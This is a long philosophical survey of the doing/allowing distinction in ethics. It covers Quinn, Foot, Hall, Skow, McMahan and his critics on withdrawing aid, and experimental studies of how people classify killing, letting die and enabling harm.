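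People often contribute to a harm in several ways at once, so Quinn needs a way to rank their contributions. One contribution is more direct than another if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. The rescue worker who leaves Charlie behind acts by driving to hospital, but the driving helps to explain Charlie's death only because it explains why the worker did not free him. The failure to free him is the more direct contribution, so the worker allows the death. If the worker pushes the boulder at Charlie, the push is the most direct contribution. The man with the furnace resembles the worker who drives on, since his errand explains the death only by explaining why he did not bring fuel.

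Quinn's account also gives the right answer about Sassan. Sassan's most direct contribution to Victor's death is pulling the trigger, and what Baxter would have done is irrelevant. The account is weaker on what makes something an action. Quinn writes that when an agent allows harm, it occurs because the agent did not perform some available kind of action. Bennett objected that this helps only someone who already knows which ways of behaving are actions. Otherwise one could describe pushing the boulder as failing to leave it where it is.

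Quinn made one exception to his rule. Suppose a passenger is on a train heading towards some drowning people whom she wants to save, and she sees a man tied to the track ahead. She could stop the train, but she lets it run on so that she can reach the others. Although her own contribution is an inaction, Quinn holds that she kills the man, because the train's movement serves her purpose and so counts as her action. If a second passenger had some other reason not to stop the train, and would not mind if someone else stopped it, Quinn says that this passenger would merely let the man die.

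Quinn's exception can classify the two passengers differently even if they sit equally still while the same train runs over the same man, and differ only in their attitudes to its progress. Under Foot's classification both forbear to prevent his death, and the abstention test counts both as allowing it. The exception has some appeal, because it seems reasonable that people who use a machine to get somewhere should answer for what it does on the way. But it violates a requirement that Howard-Snyder defended, when discussing a different case, in the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. She argued that we should be able to tell doing from allowing without referring to the agent's mental states. The exception can also give strange results. If the second passenger cannot be bothered to reach for the brake, he merely allows the death, while the woman hurrying to a rescue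 kills and so needs the stronger justification.

Quinn also tried to explain why killing should need more justification. He argued that if others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his body, and it belongs in effect to the community. Howard-Snyder replied that many ways of ranking rights would give him some say, such as putting rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. That ranking would be arbitrary, but she could not see that Quinn's argument showed anything special about negative rights either.

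Foot and Quinn disagree most sharply about barriers. In Kick, Agent's most direct contribution is the kick, so by Quinn's rule he makes the vehicle crash. McGrath's hospital case raises a problem for this rule. Bee has her tenth heart attack, and a doctor is on the way to restart her heart but will not do so if her husband signs a form refusing resuscitation. He signs, and she dies. Signing is an action, so Quinn's rule implies that he kills her, but McGrath thinks that he plainly allows her to die. Quinn said that cases of actively withdrawing aid might need "special amendments", but he never supplied them. His rule is therefore too strict in the hospital case, although Foot's is also wrong about the dam, where it is too lenient.

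### Following the energy

Neither Foot nor Quinn explains what makes a series of events a sequence that leads from agent to victim. Theories that define causation in terms of physical quantities might explain it. In 1971 the philosopher Jerrold Aronson proposed that a cause transfers a quantity such as momentum, energy or heat to the object it changes. Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe later developed theories based on processes that carry and exchange conserved quantities.

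Howard-Snyder applied this idea to doing and allowing. Someone who does harm acts on the victim, in the sense that physical forces run from agent to victim, perhaps through many intermediate objects. She added that the transfer of energy or momentum must explain the upshot. A bystander who throws a drowning man a rose transfers energy to him but does not drown him. A passenger's weight adds to a runaway trolley's momentum, but she does not kill the person it hits.

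The account captures the difference between Henry in the dusty room and Agent on Patient's chest, which Bennett's square missed. It also gives the right result for the camper, since no force runs from him to the raccoon, however many bells surround him. Howard-Snyder adds the case of a woman who is left lying on an oxygen tube after an earthquake and kills a patient by not moving. This case fits her account less well, because the woman's weight presses on the tube, not on the patient, who dies from lack of oxygen.

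The same difficulty arises when someone removes a safety net from under a falling man. The agent moves the net, but no force runs from agent to victim. Howard-Snyder offers three ways to classify such cases, without insisting on any. The first is to say that the agent allows the death, since the net does not act on the victim. The second is to widen the definition so that the agent need only act on some object and change it in a way that is necessary to explain the death. The third is to treat the case as borderline, because the agent neither acts on the victim nor simply fails to act on something.

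She did not find a clear moral difference in the transfer of energy. The transfer may help explain why killing feels worse, since a blameless driver whose car hits someone thrown in front of it is likely to be more distressed than someone who watches a death she cannot prevent. But this greater distress is not evidence that causing a death needs more justification than allowing one.

### Production and dependence

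In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argued that there are two kinds of causal relation between events, counterfactual dependence and production. In production, one event helps to bring about another. The two relations usually coincide, but either can hold alone. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw produces the breaking of the bottle, but the breaking does not depend on her throw, since Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. Sassan's shot seems related to Victor's death in the same way.

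Dependence without production occurs in cases of double prevention, in which someone prevents something that would have prevented the upshot. In Hall's example, Suzy flies a bomber towards a target while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles away, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. Suzy notices nothing and bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical process connects his shot with her plane or bombs.

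Hall argues that production must meet three conditions that double prevention does not. One is locality, which requires a continuous chain of events in space and time between the producer and what it produces. No such chain runs from Billy's guns to the bombing. Hall doubts that the enemy pilot's omissions after Billy shot him down could fill the gap. Even if omissions have locations, he sees no reason to think that these lie along the route Suzy flew.

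Production should also be intrinsic, determined by the sequence itself and the laws of nature. If the enemy's base would have ordered the pilot to return home, the bombing would no longer depend on Billy's shot, even though the shot and Suzy's flight could be exactly as before. Whether Billy's shot made any difference therefore depends on what distant officers intended.

The third condition is that if one event produces a second, and the second produces a third, then the first produces the third. If the enemy pilot's alarm clock had not rung, he would not have been in the air for Billy to shoot, so the shot depends on the ringing. The bombing in turn depends on the shot. If dependence were the same thing as production, the ringing would have helped to produce the bombing, although it only put a pilot in a position to threaten the mission.

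Hall also sketched a definition of production, though he was much more confident of the distinction than of the definition. For each moment before the upshot, he considered sets of events, with nothing superfluous in them, that would have been enough to bring it about under the laws of nature if nothing else had been happening. If there is exactly one such set at each moment, and tracing the upshot back through the intermediate steps leads to the same events, then those events are its producers. In the bomber case, Suzy's flight is in the set and Billy's shot is not, because the bombing would have needed no protection if no enemy had been in the air.

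When two people throw rocks, there is more than one such set. Hall solves this by comparing Suzy's throw with a matching sequence in which Billy does not throw. If the throw in the matching sequence is a producer, so is the real one. The match will never be perfect, if only because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, and the definition leaves open how close the match must be.

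Hall thinks that dependence is what matters for most decisions. Suppose a poor player wants only that his team should win. The team will certainly win if he stays on the sidelines and will probably lose if he plays. He can help to produce a victory only by playing, but he should obviously stay on the sidelines. Hall allows, however, that people may also care about what they produce. If something awful will happen whatever someone does, it may still matter a great deal to him whether his own behaviour helps to produce it. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing can use this point to explain why Sassan should not shoot, even if Victor will die anyway.

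### The trigger

If doing harm is producing it, Sassan no longer seems to be a problem. But in 2000 Jonathan Schaffer had pointed to what happens inside a gun, an example Skow (2023) describes in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear holds back a compressed spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge, and the powder explodes and fires the bullet.

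The energy that kills Victor therefore comes from the spring and the powder. Sassan's finger only moves the sear, which stops the sear from preventing the spring from uncoiling. If double prevention is never production, then Sassan does not produce Victor's death by pulling the trigger. Applying Hall's definition to the gun gives the same result, since a compressed spring with nothing in its way would be enough to fire the bullet. The case is also a problem for Foot's account, because the sear is a barrier and she counts removing a barrier as enabling, which makes one of the clearest possible killings a case of allowing someone to die.

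The same problem arises with other weapons. A bullet or a knife in the heart kills by stopping the heart from supplying the brain with oxygen, which is again double prevention. Schaffer found the same structure in muscles, which contract because calcium prevents the protein tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. In Push, energy passes from Agent's arm to the vehicle, but a strict process account would have to begin the sequence at the muscles of his arm and leave out his decision to push.

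One can accept this result and change the moral principle instead. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, holds that double prevention is never causation, but admits that shooting someone in the heart looks as bad as stabbing him there. He proposes that it is worse to be either a cause or a "near-cause" of harm than to allow it, and counts only some double preventions as near-causes. Skow objects that Moore cannot define the term. Howard-Snyder's wider definition of acting on someone would also cover the gun, since Sassan acts on the sear and its new position is needed to explain the death. But the definition would cover Billy too, since he acts on the enemy's plane and its destruction is needed to explain the bombing, so it no longer distinguishes production from double prevention.

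McGrath replies that doing and allowing do not exclude each other. People may assume otherwise because they think of allowing as whatever is not doing. She compares the two with ahead and behind on a sphere, where anything one can reach by walking straight ahead one can also reach by turning round and walking the other way. She holds that an agent makes an outcome occur by causing it through a connection, and allows it by causing it through an omission or by removing something that would have prevented it. The same act can meet both conditions. Bert's bomb is connected to the villagers' deaths and also removes a barrier, so he both makes them drown and allows them to drown. Bee's husband only allows her death, because no connection runs from his signature to it. McGrath sets out this view in a thesis chapter with the same title as her article *Causation and the making/allowing distinction*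 (2003).

Whether this solves the problem of the trigger depends on what a connection is. If it is a transfer of energy, Sassan's finger is still not connected with Victor's death, but if it is an unbroken chain of neighbouring events, the finger is connected, because the sear touches the spring. McGrath counts shooting someone as making the person die, but she explains connection through examples and leaves its definition to others. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on a definition soon. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) surveys the main theories, including process theories, and concludes that none fully reduces causation to something else.

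McGrath does not think that the distinction has the moral weight people give it. In one of her cases, Alec's bomb is on the dam and Curt is about to defuse it, but Bert knocks Curt to the ground and the bomb goes off. Bert has only prevented a rescue, so he allows the flood without making it happen. If that seems no better than throwing the bomb himself, then a connection with the deaths cannot make the moral difference, at least in this case.

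Skow instead divides double prevention into two kinds. In blocking, someone stops a would-be preventer before it has begun to prevent anything, as Billy does when he shoots down the enemy pilot. In interrupting, someone stops a preventer that is already holding a process back. Skow argues that interrupting is causation and blocking is not. When Sassan pulls the trigger, the sear is already holding back the spring, so he interrupts it and causes the shot. If two pillars are leaning on each other and someone pushes one away, the push likewise causes the other to fall.

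This explains why Hall's arguments seem convincing about the bomber but not about the gun. Something holding a process back is normally in contact with it, as the sear is with the spring, so interrupting does not require action at a distance. Skow also denies that the shot passes through an omission. When the sear stops pressing on the spring, a change occurs, and he counts changes as positive events. He also could not find a case of interrupting that leads to an absurd result like the one about the alarm clock.

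The distinction gives plausible verdicts on McGrath's cases. The dam was already holding back the water, so Bert causes the flood. The doctor had not yet begun to save Bee when her husband signed the form, so the husband does not cause her death. But the verdict on Kick depends on when Agent kicks the rock away. If the vehicle is already resting against the rock, he interrupts the rock and causes the crash. In Bennett's story the vehicle has not yet reached the rock, so the kick counts as blocking and Agent does not cause the crash. It is hard to believe that a few seconds matter so much. Woollard objects to reading Foot in terms of earlier threats because the difference between doing and allowing cannot depend on chronology, and that objection seems to apply here too.

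Rickless also disagrees with Skow about interrupting. He describes a man with a noose round his neck, standing on a trapdoor that has begun to break but that a laser holds in place. Someone turns the laser away, and the man falls. Rickless thinks this is morally like allowing harm, because the sequence was already under way, whereas Skow thinks it is as bad as standard cases of causing harm.

Skow concedes that passive euthanasia is a problem for his view. A machine that keeps a patient alive is preventing her death, so anyone who disconnects it causes her to die. Yet many people think disconnecting it is easier to justify than giving her a painless poison. Skow tentatively answers, following Moore, that disconnecting the machine may be morally equivalent to allowing harm, even though it causes the death. This holds if disconnecting it only returns the patient to the state she would have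 been in without it, and if it would have been permissible never to provide it. The second condition depends on what people owed her, so no theory of energy or production can show whether it holds.

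## Withdrawing aid and removing barriers: McMahan, his critics and the experiments, 1993 to 2020

Doctors usually describe switching off a respirator as letting the patient die, even though it is an action and a patient who depends on the respirator dies as a result. Snatching a net from under a falling man is also an action, but hardly anybody would call it letting him die. Skow could distinguish such cases only by what people owed the victim. In 1993 Jeff McMahan had tried to distinguish them by where the aid came from and whether it was already working.

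### The cases

In McMahan's Burning Building, someone jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net below and hurries off to other work. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away, and the jumper dies. In the other, the firefighter moves the net to catch five other people. In McMahan's Impoverished Village, a man has given his accountant full control of his money. He learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save lives in a remote village, and he telephones to stop the gift.

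In Samuel Rickless's case Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. In Gallows, from Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow, an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever. In an example from Bennett's lectures, a potential benefactor rings her attorney to cancel a direct debit that would have saved a starving child.

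The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the enemy and the man at the gallows as apparently clear cases of doing harm, and Impoverished Village and Hospital as apparently clear cases of allowing it. But in all four cases the agent acts, without touching the victim, to remove something that stood between the victim and death. So Quinn's rule counts them all as doing harm, and Foot's, as most people read it, counts them all as allowing it.

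### McMahan's three questions

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) looked for the empirical criteria that govern how people use "killing" and "letting die" when someone removes aid or protection. He asked whether the person who removes the aid also provided it, whether the aid is self-sustaining or needs more from its provider, and whether it is operative, meaning already holding off the harm, or has not yet begun to work.

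The rule is that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if and only if he provided the barrier and it was either not yet operative or not self-sustaining, meaning that it could not go on working without him. Otherwise, he does harm. A person who removes someone else's barrier therefore does harm, unless he acts on that person's behalf. The following table applies the rule to the cases. The verdicts on the direct debit and on Bennett's Kick are inferences from the rule.

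| Case | Remover provided it? | Self-sustaining? | Operative? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Building, firefighter | Yes | Yes | No | Allows |
| Burning Building, enemy | No | Yes | No | Does |
| Impoverished Village | Yes | No | No | Allows |
| Direct debit | Yes | No | No | Allows |
| Hospital | Yes | No | Yes | Allows |
| Gallows, someone else's trapdoor | No | Yes | Yes | Does |
| Gallows, the agent's own trapdoor | Yes | Arguably not | Yes | Arguably allows |
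| Kick, someone else placed the rock | No | Yes | No | Does |
| Kick, Agent placed the rock | Yes | Yes | No | Allows |

Most of these verdicts match what people would say. The exception is the version of Gallows in which the agent owns the trapdoor. If a barrier counts as needing more from its provider because it uses his property, an executioner who owns the gallows seems merely to allow an innocent man to hang.

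Because the rule depends on whether aid is operative, it also has some of the sensitivity to timing that looked strange in Skow's account. The firefighter can move the net without killing anyone only while the jumper is in the air. McMahan can defend this cut-off a little better than Skow can, because aid that has not begun to work resembles an offer nobody has yet accepted, and people can usually withdraw an offer. Still, the jumper has nothing but the net to rely on during the two-second fall.

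McMahan allows one agent to act on behalf of another, or several to act as a team. It would be strange if the first firefighter let the jumper die by moving the net to save five others, but a colleague who moved it for the same reason killed him. Similarly, a doctor who disconnects a patient at the aid provider's request may count as letting the patient die, even though the doctor did not provide the aid.

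In 1993 McMahan also held that withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the agent is not responsible for the victim's need. He later treated this condition as unnecessary. Someone who infects another person with a fatal disease, keeps him alive for a time and then disconnects him has killed him by infecting him, but the disconnecting, taken by itself, lets him die.

Jason Hanna has argued that allowing one's own earlier conduct to kill someone is worse than merely letting someone die but not as bad as killing. Suppose that someone poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it. If she must choose between warning him and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must warn him, so failing to warn him would be worse than merely allowing a death. But if an unconscious person is lying across the only road, she may not drive over that person to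 deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. If failing to warn the five were as bad as killing them, she should drive over the one, because killing one person is better than killing five. McMahan's rule can classify her failure to warn only as killing or as letting die, and neither classification fits both cases.

Although the rule agrees with common judgments better than Quinn's or Foot's does, McMahan was not sure that those judgments should be kept. The quotation collection *doing and allowing* reproduces a passage from the end of his article in which he asks the reader to think of all the good in a whole human life. When someone must kill one person to save two, McMahan finds it hard to believe that how the agent acts on that single occasion matters more than the whole extra life that would otherwise be lost.

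### Whose respirator is it?

The rule's weak point is the idea that aid may need more from its provider. A respirator needs no further effort from the person who switched it on, so one might expect it to count as self-sustaining. In his book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan answers that aid is not self-sustaining if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider", even when the provider has nothing left to do. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu object in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) that if resources properly belong to someone, he may rightfully use them. They suspect that McMahan counts these withdrawals as letting die because he already thinks them permissible.

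If they are right, a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing cannot use the rule to explain why doctors may withdraw treatment. The defender's explanation is that the doctors would only be letting the patient die, which is circular if the withdrawal counts as letting die only because doctors may do it. McMahan himself warns against this mistake with the case of a mother who does not feed her baby. Many people say that she killed the baby, but he thinks that she let it die and that people call it killing because it is just as wrong.

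Persson and Savulescu agree about the mother. They contrast this view with Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that an agent lets a patient die only if the agent is at liberty to behave in the way that leads to the death. By Thomson's condition, the mother does not let her baby die, because she is not at liberty to starve it.

Two of their cases suggest that property is the wrong test for whether someone kills or lets die. On McMahan's account, as he acknowledges, a man who takes his own fish out of an aquarium lets them die, since he supplied the water, whereas someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. Persson and Savulescu add that, on this account, if one fish from the sea has slipped into the tank, the owner who empties it kills that fish and lets the others die.

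In the other case, someone leaves a shelter that he has been heating and walks out into a blizzard, much as Captain Oates did on Scott's expedition to the South Pole. He was providing the aid himself, and it required more from him because the fire needed wood. By McMahan's rule he lets himself die, but he seems to bring about his own death. He would have let himself die if he had stayed inside and stopped feeding the fire. Persson and Savulescu chose suicide because commonsense morality does not treat killing oneself as worse than letting oneself die, so moral opinions should not distort the classification. They are arguing against McMahan's claim that removing a fetus whole in an abortion can count as letting it die of its own vulnerability.

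The charge of circularity, however, depends on inferring too quickly that a person may withdraw whatever belongs to her. If the mother owned a ventilator that was keeping her baby alive, McMahan's rule would imply that she let the baby die by taking it away, but taking it away would still be wrong.

Ownership can also be a matter of record. A hospital clerk can look up who owns a ventilator without having any opinion on whether someone may switch it off. McMahan's 1993 account seems to depend on even less, since he wrote that life support "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs from him", and whether a provider could be using a machine for something else is an ordinary question of fact.

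But these factual versions of the test give results that McMahan would not want. A thief who connects a patient to a stolen respirator also gives up other uses of it, so a test of opportunity cost would imply that the thief lets the patient die by taking it back. The word "properly" rules out the thief, but only by appealing to who ought to have the machine. Legal title would rule him out without that appeal, but then switching off the same respirator might count as killing in one country and letting die in another with different property laws. It is hard to see why that difference should affect how wrong a death is.

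So the rule can classify cases without treating ownership as a moral notion, but ownership probably has to be one if the classification is to carry moral weight. This conclusion is less damaging than Persson and Savulescu's, since having a moral claim to a machine is not the same as being permitted to turn it off. But it means that McMahan cannot have the purely empirical criteria he set out to find. Woollard later made belonging an explicit part of her account.

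### Letting something happen

Persson and Savulescu propose an analysis that does not mention property. On their account, a person lets something be the case at a given time if and only if four conditions hold:

- it will be the case unless something about the situation, as the person correctly understands it, changes;
- the person knows, or correctly believes, that he can prevent it by causing a change;
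- he decides not to cause any such change;
- it is the case because of that decision.

It follows that things turn out as they would have if the person had made no decision. This is close to Donagan's abstention test, but Persson and Savulescu also require knowledge. By their definition, a man who does not know he could close a railway gate does not let it stand open, though Bennett would count him as relevant to its being open. They also address cases in which the result would have come about anyway. If someone decides to move a finger that was about to twitch, he does not let it move, because he decided to cause the movement. The same presumably applies to Sassan, who decides to shoot a man whom Baxter would otherwise have shot.

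Disconnecting a patient from life support is a change, and he would have lived on if nobody had decided to make it. Whoever disconnects him therefore causes his death, no matter who owns the machine. Persson and Savulescu do not call this killing, because they reserve "kill" for whatever people would single out as the cause of death, which here is the disease. Otherwise a man who infected someone and later disconnected him from another person's life-support machine would have killed him twice.

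Their example from the courts is Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 Britain's Law Lords authorised the removal of his feeding tube and classed it as letting him die. On Persson and Savulescu's account, removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty bag of food would have let him die. The classification therefore depends on how the equipment is designed. If a ventilator runs until someone turns it off, doctors who end the treatment cause a death, but if it stops every hour, they can let the patient die by not restarting it. This doesn't trouble Persson and Savulescu, who think the classification makes no moral difference, but it is a problem for defenders of the doctrine.

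In *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, Bronner (2018) responds to critics including Persson and Savulescu. He argues that they count any act that makes the difference between life and death as a cause. By that standard, a doctor who writes an order not to resuscitate a patient causes the patient's death, yet not even the critics accuse her of breaking the rule against killing patients. In another of his cases, a doctor is stopping a shooting victim's bleeding with her fingers. The man demands that she stop touching him, so she takes her fingers out of the wounds, and he dies. Bronner infers that the rule against killing patients concerns doing harm. He says that a doctor who withdraws aid stops preventing harm, and so allows something else to do it.

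This reasoning works well for the doctor with her fingers in the wounds, because she herself had been preventing the death, but less well for someone who turns off a machine that a stranger started. The enemy in Burning Building never began preventing the jumper's death, so he cannot stop preventing it. Bronner would still need something like McMahan's question about who provided the aid.

The case of the wounds also helps answer an objection that Persson and Savulescu draw from the ordinary meaning of "let". A provider who leaves a respirator running lets the patient live. By McMahan's rule, he would let the patient die by turning it off, so he lets something happen either way. Persson and Savulescu think this impossible, because the alternative to letting something happen should be causing something that prevents it. But the doctor who keeps her fingers where they are keeps the wounded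 man alive, and nobody would say that she lets him live. So it is not odd to say that she lets him die by stopping. The objection is strong only when the aid continues without effort, and in those cases McMahan has to rely on the provider's property.

McMahan replies that analyses of this kind classify innocent people as killers. Suppose a man tries to use a bystander as a shield against a deadly threat, and the bystander struggles free. If doing something to a person that immediately results in his death is always killing him, the bystander kills the man. Persson and Savulescu answer that the bystander permissibly causes the threat to kill the man. They add that if the man had won the struggle and the bullets had hit the bystander, McMahan would probably agree that the man caused the bystander's death. It would be curious if the man caused a death when he won, but the bystander merely let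 someone be killed when he won.

### Shock and Kamm's two properties

Persson and Savulescu reject the doctrine as well as McMahan's rule, and they use a case called Shock to argue against it. A machine has been giving a dying patient a drug, and his body has adapted to it so completely that he would die of shock without it. His doctors discover that the drug is not prolonging his life. He will fall into a coma in a few minutes and die soon afterwards without waking. If they switch off the machine now, he will die of shock just when the coma would have begun.

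Switching off the machine would create a new cause of death, so it would count as killing the patient even in Persson and Savulescu's narrow sense. But he would have the same amount of conscious life either way, and they think it unreasonable to insist that the doctors leave the machine on. If switching it off were even slightly better for him, the doctors should do it. Killing is therefore not always harder to justify than letting die.

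Their conclusion holds for a patient who loses only a short period of unconsciousness. The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns harm, and it is not clear that this patient suffers any. Shock shows that an act is not harder to justify merely because it counts as killing, but a defender of the doctrine could agree and still require a much stronger reason for killing someone with years to live.

Frances Kamm, who defends the doctrine, conceded in 1996 that a killing of this type has practically the same moral weight as letting someone die by ending aid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that every case of letting die has two properties that can make it easier to justify than killing: the victim loses only life he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and the agent would otherwise suffer interference. Some killings also have both properties, and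 Kamm holds that these are morally equivalent to letting die.

The patient in Shock loses only life that the machine would have given him, so Kamm can say that the doctors kill him and that this hardly matters. The jumper in Burning Building would have survived without any help from his enemy. Kamm's properties therefore explain much the same judgments as McMahan's rule, and she does not first have to decide how to classify each case. But we still have to decide whose help the victim was relying on. If the fire brigade owns the net and the enemy's taxes paid for part of it, nobody would conclude that the jumper depended on his enemy's help, but Kamm's wording does not explain why.

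In another case from Persson and Savulescu, Allergy, doctors try a drug that offers the only chance of prolonging a patient's life, and it sets off a fatal allergic reaction. If they leave the drug running, the allergy will kill him, and if they stop it, the original disease will kill him just as soon. On McMahan's account, the doctors would let him die of the disease if they stopped the drug and of the allergy if they left it running. Persson and Savulescu again object that people cannot be letting something happen no matter what they do. But a doctor who can treat only one of a patient's two fatal diseases lets him die of the other, whichever she treats. This is not paradoxical as long as we say which cause of death she allows.

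### All doings, all allowings or a third kind

McMahan's critics can avoid questions about ownership by classifying every removal the same way, as Quinn and Bennett do when they count all removals as doing harm. Few of the ways the man in Impoverished Village could have moved would have amounted to telephoning his accountant, so by Bennett's measure he is positively relevant to the villagers' deaths. To make this believable, critics who take this view need to explain why he seems only to let the villagers die. They could borrow Persson and Savulescu's suggestion that people call it letting die because they think he is permitted to keep his money.

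Rickless takes the opposite view and attributes people's judgment about Burning Building to the enemy's malice. A passer-by who moves the net from under one person to save five does the same thing without malice, and Rickless thinks this is morally like allowing the one to die. Malice explains Gallows less easily, and Rickless argues that in this case no threat was under way until someone pulled the lever, so pulling it starts a harmful sequence and counts as doing harm. His account thus depends on whether a threat was already under way, as does his defence of Foot against Quinn's story about the furnace.

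Other philosophers have concluded that removals are neither doings nor allowings. Matthew Hanser describes them as preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is a separate kind of conduct but no worse than allowing harm, unless the resources the victim needs belong to someone other than the agent. His verdicts resemble McMahan's, since the enemy removes a net that is not his and the man with the accountant keeps his own money.

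Timothy Hall calls the third kind "denials of resources" and thinks it is morally distinct too. He argues that nobody has found anything important that taking a resource away shares with failing to act. He also points out that the morality of a denial depends largely on who has a right to the resource, unlike in standard cases of doing or allowing harm. We can see that pushing a man off a cliff is wrong without knowing who owns what. In Hall's view, the rule against pushing him rests on rights that people have before any political arrangements exist, but rules about denying resources do not. If Hall is right, the role of property that Persson and Savulescu treat as an error of McMahan's is a real feature of removals.

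Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the third kind enabling, and define it without mentioning property. On their account, an agent does harm if something he did is relevant to the harm and a complete causal process links that action to it. He enables harm if he acted in a relevant way but no complete process links his action to the harm, and he allows harm if he did not act in a relevant way. They hold that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

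This definition does not refer to ownership, so it puts the firefighter and the enemy in the same category, and any moral difference between them must come from something else. It also faces the problem of the trigger. If moving the sear out of a spring's way breaks the causal process, then people who shoot their victims only enable the victims' deaths. Persson and Savulescu also have something like a third kind, since their remover neither kills the patient nor lets him die, but they see no moral importance in the difference between killing someone and causing something else to kill him.

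### What people say when asked

Barry and Øverland thought that ordinary judgments support their third category, and they tested this with Matthew Lindauer in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014). The paper adapts Bennett's vehicle stories so that the agent is called John and a cart injures a man called Tom at the foot of a hill. Push and Stayback otherwise follow Bennett, and Remove corresponds to Kick. In the fourth story, Interpose, Tom could get clear of the cart, but John blocks his escape with a rock.

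Each story had a culpable version, in which John knows that Tom is there and could easily behave differently, and an innocent version, in which he does not know and could not be expected to. The researchers ran three experiments, each with 240 new participants from the United States recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read one of the eight versions, so each version received 30 answers per experiment. In the first experiment, people chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The table gives the culpable version's result first, then the innocent version's.

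| Story | "Allowing" when there were two options | "Enabling" when there were three | Mean agreement on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 17%, 43% | 13%, 53% | 6.17, 4.87 |
| Stayback | 90%, 93% | 20%, 17% | 4.27, 2.63 |
| Interpose | 40%, 60% | 53%, 77% | 6.00, 2.60 |
| Remove | 37%, 80% | 37%, 63% | 5.87, 2.50 |

When participants had two options, Remove fell between the two standard cases. After adjusting for John's culpability, the odds of a participant choosing "allowing" were 3.66 times as high for Remove as for Push, and about a ninth as high as for Stayback. Barry and colleagues take this to show that removals fit neither category. But each person gave only one answer, so an intermediate percentage means that people disagreed. The description of Remove also leaves out who put the rock there, so people who thought as McMahan does would have had to guess, and they would probably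 have disagreed too.

The results with three options are weaker evidence than they look. In the culpable version of Remove, 11 people chose enabling, 10 chose doing and 9 chose allowing, which is about what random choice would produce. "Enabling" was also the most common answer for the innocent version of Push, although Push is supposed to be the plainest case of doing harm. Overall, participants chose "enabling" more often for Remove than for Push, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Interpose gives the authors better support, since more than half the participants chose "enabling" in both versions.

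The compensation ratings are more informative. When John was culpable, people thought he should compensate Tom to about the same extent whether he had pushed the cart, removed the rock or blocked Tom's escape, and less if he had failed to stop the cart. When he was innocent, they rated removing the rock and blocking the escape no differently from failing to stop the cart, and thought only the push still called for much compensation. People therefore distinguished an innocent push from an innocent removal, even though many would have called both enabling.

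The first experiment also gives Rickless some support. When John was innocent, the share of "allowing" answers for Remove rose from 37 per cent to 80 per cent, which fits Rickless's claim that malice distorts judgments about the enemy. But innocence also raised the share for Push, from 17 to 43 per cent, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. If Rickless discounts the judgment that the enemy kills on the grounds that blame affects it, he has to ask whether to discount judgments about people who push carts for the same reason.

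Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, had already reported two experiments in which people were more likely to describe morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing. *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, a summary of later work, describes one of them. Participants read about a doctor whose conduct resulted in a homeless patient's death. Half read that he was concerned for the patient's dignity, and half that he despised the patient and wanted to save time and hospital resources. His conduct was the same in both versions. Participants who condemned euthanasia were more likely to say that he had ended the patient's life.

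Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020), in *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?*, studied the withdrawal of aid directly. They asked 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople about doctors who withheld a ventilator, removed one or gave a lethal injection. Half the participants read that the patient had consented, and half that the patient had objected. All participants then judged whether the doctor had ended the patient's life or allowed it to end, whether the doctor or the illness had caused the death, and whether the doctor had killed the patient, let the patient die or enabled the death.

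The patient's consent mattered most. When the patient wished to die, participants tended to treat the illness as the cause and say that the doctor had allowed the patient's life to end; otherwise, they tended to treat the doctor as the cause. This happened with omissions as well as with injections. Whether the doctor acted had a smaller effect, and only among laypeople, since the medical participants based the distinction on consent alone. When given the option, many participants preferred to say that the doctor had enabled the death.

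Hannikainen, Monasterio-Astobiza and Rodríguez-Arias (2020), who worked on this study, connect the result with a theory of Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser. On this theory, a doctor kills a patient when the death results from a breach of medical duty, and that duty depends on the patient's wishes. The theory closely resembles Thomson's condition. It would make the doctrine nearly empty in medicine, because calling a death a "killing" would already mean that the doctor should not have brought it about.

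These findings make Persson and Savulescu's suspicion about McMahan more plausible, since they suggest that people's judgments about what is permissible routinely affect what they call letting die. If so, the fact that people call withdrawal "letting die" is not independent evidence that withdrawal is permissible. The findings do not rule out a neutral distinction. Bennett always held that ordinary speech might not match the concept behind it, and the rating of an innocent push suggests that something other than blame affects people's views about compensation.

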